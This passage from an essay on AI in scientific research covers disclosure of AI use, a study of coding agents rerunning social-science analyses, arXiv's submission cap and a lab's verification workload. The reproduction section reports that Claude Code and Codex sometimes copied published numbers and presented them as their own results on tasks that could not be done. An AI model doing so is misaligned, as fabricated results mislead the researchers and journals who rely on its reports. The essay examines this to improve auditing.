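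Ntampaka and her colleagues suggest a fuller record of the tool and version, its purpose, which outputs the authors accepted or rejected, and how they changed and checked them. Such a record is hard to keep up. Even their own paper's disclosure, which names ChatGPT and Claude and lists what the tools helped with, gives no versions.

### Agents that rerun published analyses

Many published numbers are wrong because of a mistake in the code or in copying its output. Rerunning the analysis catches such mistakes, but few referees have time to do it. A second study by Alizadeh's group, *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI agents could. The researchers built 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. A typical task was to run the original code on the original data and report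 a particular coefficient.

The researchers removed titles and names from the files and ran each agent three times. They kept only results that came out the same when people ran the code three times, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data were missing. The right answer on those ten was to report that the analysis could not be done.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct | 93.4% | 62.1% |
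| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given only code and data | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given the published paper too | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given the paper and a prompt to match it | 70.0% | 60.0% |

Broken scripts explain part of the gap between the agents. Claude Code repaired every one, while Codex gave up on 17.8% of tasks. Even on the tasks it finished, Codex got only 75.5% right. These percentages measure the agents' performance but reveal little about how much of social science is reproducible, because the researchers had already excluded papers whose code didn't work.

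The last row shows the effect of wording. The prompt told the agents to explore other defensible approaches and choose the results that "most closely align" with the paper. On the impossible tasks, both agents sometimes copied numbers from the paper and presented them as their own. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, but for Claude Code, having the paper was enough to cause the problem. Its scores of 63.3% and 70% differ by two of 30 attempts (ten tasks run three times). Codex fell from 27 correct attempts to 18 when prompted.

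Yet the same prompt raised Codex's overall score from 62.1% to 74.1%, because the agent kept trying when a script failed. Persistence lets an agent repair someone else's broken code, but it also leads the agent to make up a number when there is none to find. Anyone choosing between the prompts by average accuracy would have picked the one that encouraged fabrication.

Suppose a journal has Claude Code audit 100 papers, ten of which lack essential data. At the rates in the study, an agent without access to the published papers would flag all ten, along with about 20 sound papers by mistake. A person would then have 30 papers to check instead of 100. If the agent had the published papers, it would wrongly flag about 18 sound ones and pass about four of the ten that lack data. So the agent should never see the expected answer, and it should be told to report what the code produces. A person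 or a simple script can compare the numbers afterwards.

Rerunning cannot find a bad design. The employee model that predicted its own made-up label would have reproduced perfectly.

Machine-checked proof is a stricter form of rerunning, and Lean rejects an invalid step however the prompt is worded. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the paper, so a sensible rule would require authors to publish the Lean file and sign to confirm that the two match. But the method covers only mathematics and neighbouring subjects, and even OpenAI supplied checkable code for fewer than half of its October manuscripts.

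### Limits on volume

All these checks take people's time, and the growing number of papers is using it up. In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that from 1 October each submitter could post at most two papers a month, and called the cap a "stopgap". The Decoder reported that arXiv already required review and position papers in computer science to have passed peer review.

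The cap has not stopped the growth so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, up 4.4% on September, compared with average monthly growth of about 2.8% over the previous two years. One month proves little, and the total might have risen further without the cap. But the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies to whoever submits a paper, so a team of five can take turns and post ten a month. The cap also does not stop someone from posting one careless paper a year.

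Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the pace of science depend on how many hours volunteer moderators can work, and notes that rejected papers count towards the cap. Her objection is fair in the case of productive groups whose work is sound. An archive could address it by raising the cap for people whose earlier papers have held up, much as arXiv already eases restrictions on suspended authors who pass peer review.

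### One paper through a laboratory

The guide by Ntampaka and her colleagues shows how such rules might work in a single group. It describes four deliberately exaggerated kinds of laboratory, each of which puts a different priority first: speed, training, reliability or data security. Each member of the group scores 11 priorities from one to five, and the group discusses where the scores differ before it writes any rules.

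Imagine an astronomy group of a professor, a postdoc and a doctoral student whose scores put reliability first. They want to know whether galaxies in crowded regions form fewer stars. The guide's sample policy, which a real astronomy group adopted in early 2025, has five questions to answer before using any AI output:

- Is the method secure enough?
- Would I stake my reputation on the output?
- Do I have the expertise to evaluate it?
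- Does it leave me with enough ownership of the work?
- Does it meet the rules of the place where I will submit it?

The student has never written this kind of analysis, so their answer to the question about expertise is no. The postdoc therefore prompts the agent, while the student codes a small version by hand and uses AI only as a tutor. The postdoc writes down the planned analysis before the agent sees any data, and saves the prompts, the model version and each version of the code.

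The guide requires whoever uses the tool to verify its output, and they may not pass the job to a junior colleague. The group adds one check by someone else, because the person who wrote the prompt is in a poor position to notice what it left out. The hours below are invented.

| Work | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Extra checking | Who checks, and how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the literature | 20 | 6 | 6 | The student opens every cited paper |
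| Analysis | 60 | 14 | 18 | The postdoc reads the code and compares its output with 200 galaxies measured by hand |
| Independent rerun | 0 | 0 | 4 | A colleague runs an agent that has not seen the draft |
| Writing | 40 | 20 | 4 | All three authors read every claim |
| Records and disclosure | 0 | 0 | 2 | The postdoc |
| Total | 120 | 40 | 34 | |

AI saves the group 80 hours, but checking uses 34 of them, or about 43%. The paper takes 74 hours instead of 120, a speed-up of 1.6 times instead of the threefold speed-up the group would get without the extra checks. Among the scientists in Google's study who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it on verification, so this group is careful but not extreme. If it wrote three papers in the time of one, it would need 102 hours of extra checking and would be more tempted to skim.

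For *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam and Choi (2026) watched 15 researchers think aloud as they explored literature with AI. The tools' uniformly confident tone made it hard to tell which outputs needed the most scrutiny, and checking them often added mental effort instead of saving it. Eleven of the participants were doctoral students, and all 15 used tools chosen by Gautam and Choi, so experienced users may find it easier.

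The postdoc takes the other two authors through the analysis until each can answer a question from the guide: if the work fails, do I understand it well enough to claim responsibility? All three then sign, including the professor, who never used the agent, and they write the disclosure to fit the journal. The postdoc uses one of two monthly arXiv submissions.

### A result no author can check

Even this group could not check some results an AI might produce, such as a 400-page proof, a calculation too long for anyone to follow, or a summary of 10,000 papers. Chesterman and Loy think the central issue is whether anyone understands how such a claim arose well enough to lend it credibility. Springer Nature's rules put AI use that is opaque or "creates non-verifiable outputs" in the red group. Read strictly, these rules could bar a true result because its authors cannot follow how the AI reached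 it.

Mathematicians faced this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, too many to do by hand. Doubts lingered until others repeated the work with different programs, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked version. Nobody read all the cases, but people could examine the method used to check them.

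That suggests a weaker but more honest form of accountability, in which authors sign for the checks they made and state what they left unchecked. For a long calculation, they could report that a separately written program gives the same answer and that the method is right in simple cases with known solutions. For the summary of 10,000 papers, they could check a random sample of its entries. If 300 entries contain no errors, they can be 95% confident that the overall error rate is below about 1% (three divided by the sample size). If only a future experiment can test a result, they should label it a prediction and give a confidence score, as AlphaFold does for its structures.

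Accountability would then mean that authors bear the consequences if the checks they reported turn out to be false or careless. They can accept that without understanding every step, just as a project leader in particle physics answers for detectors that no single person fully understands. But signing a paper does not make an unchecked claim reliable. If authors can offer no independent check, a journal should refuse the paper however willing they are to sign, because penalising them after an error comes out does little for people who have already relied on the paper.
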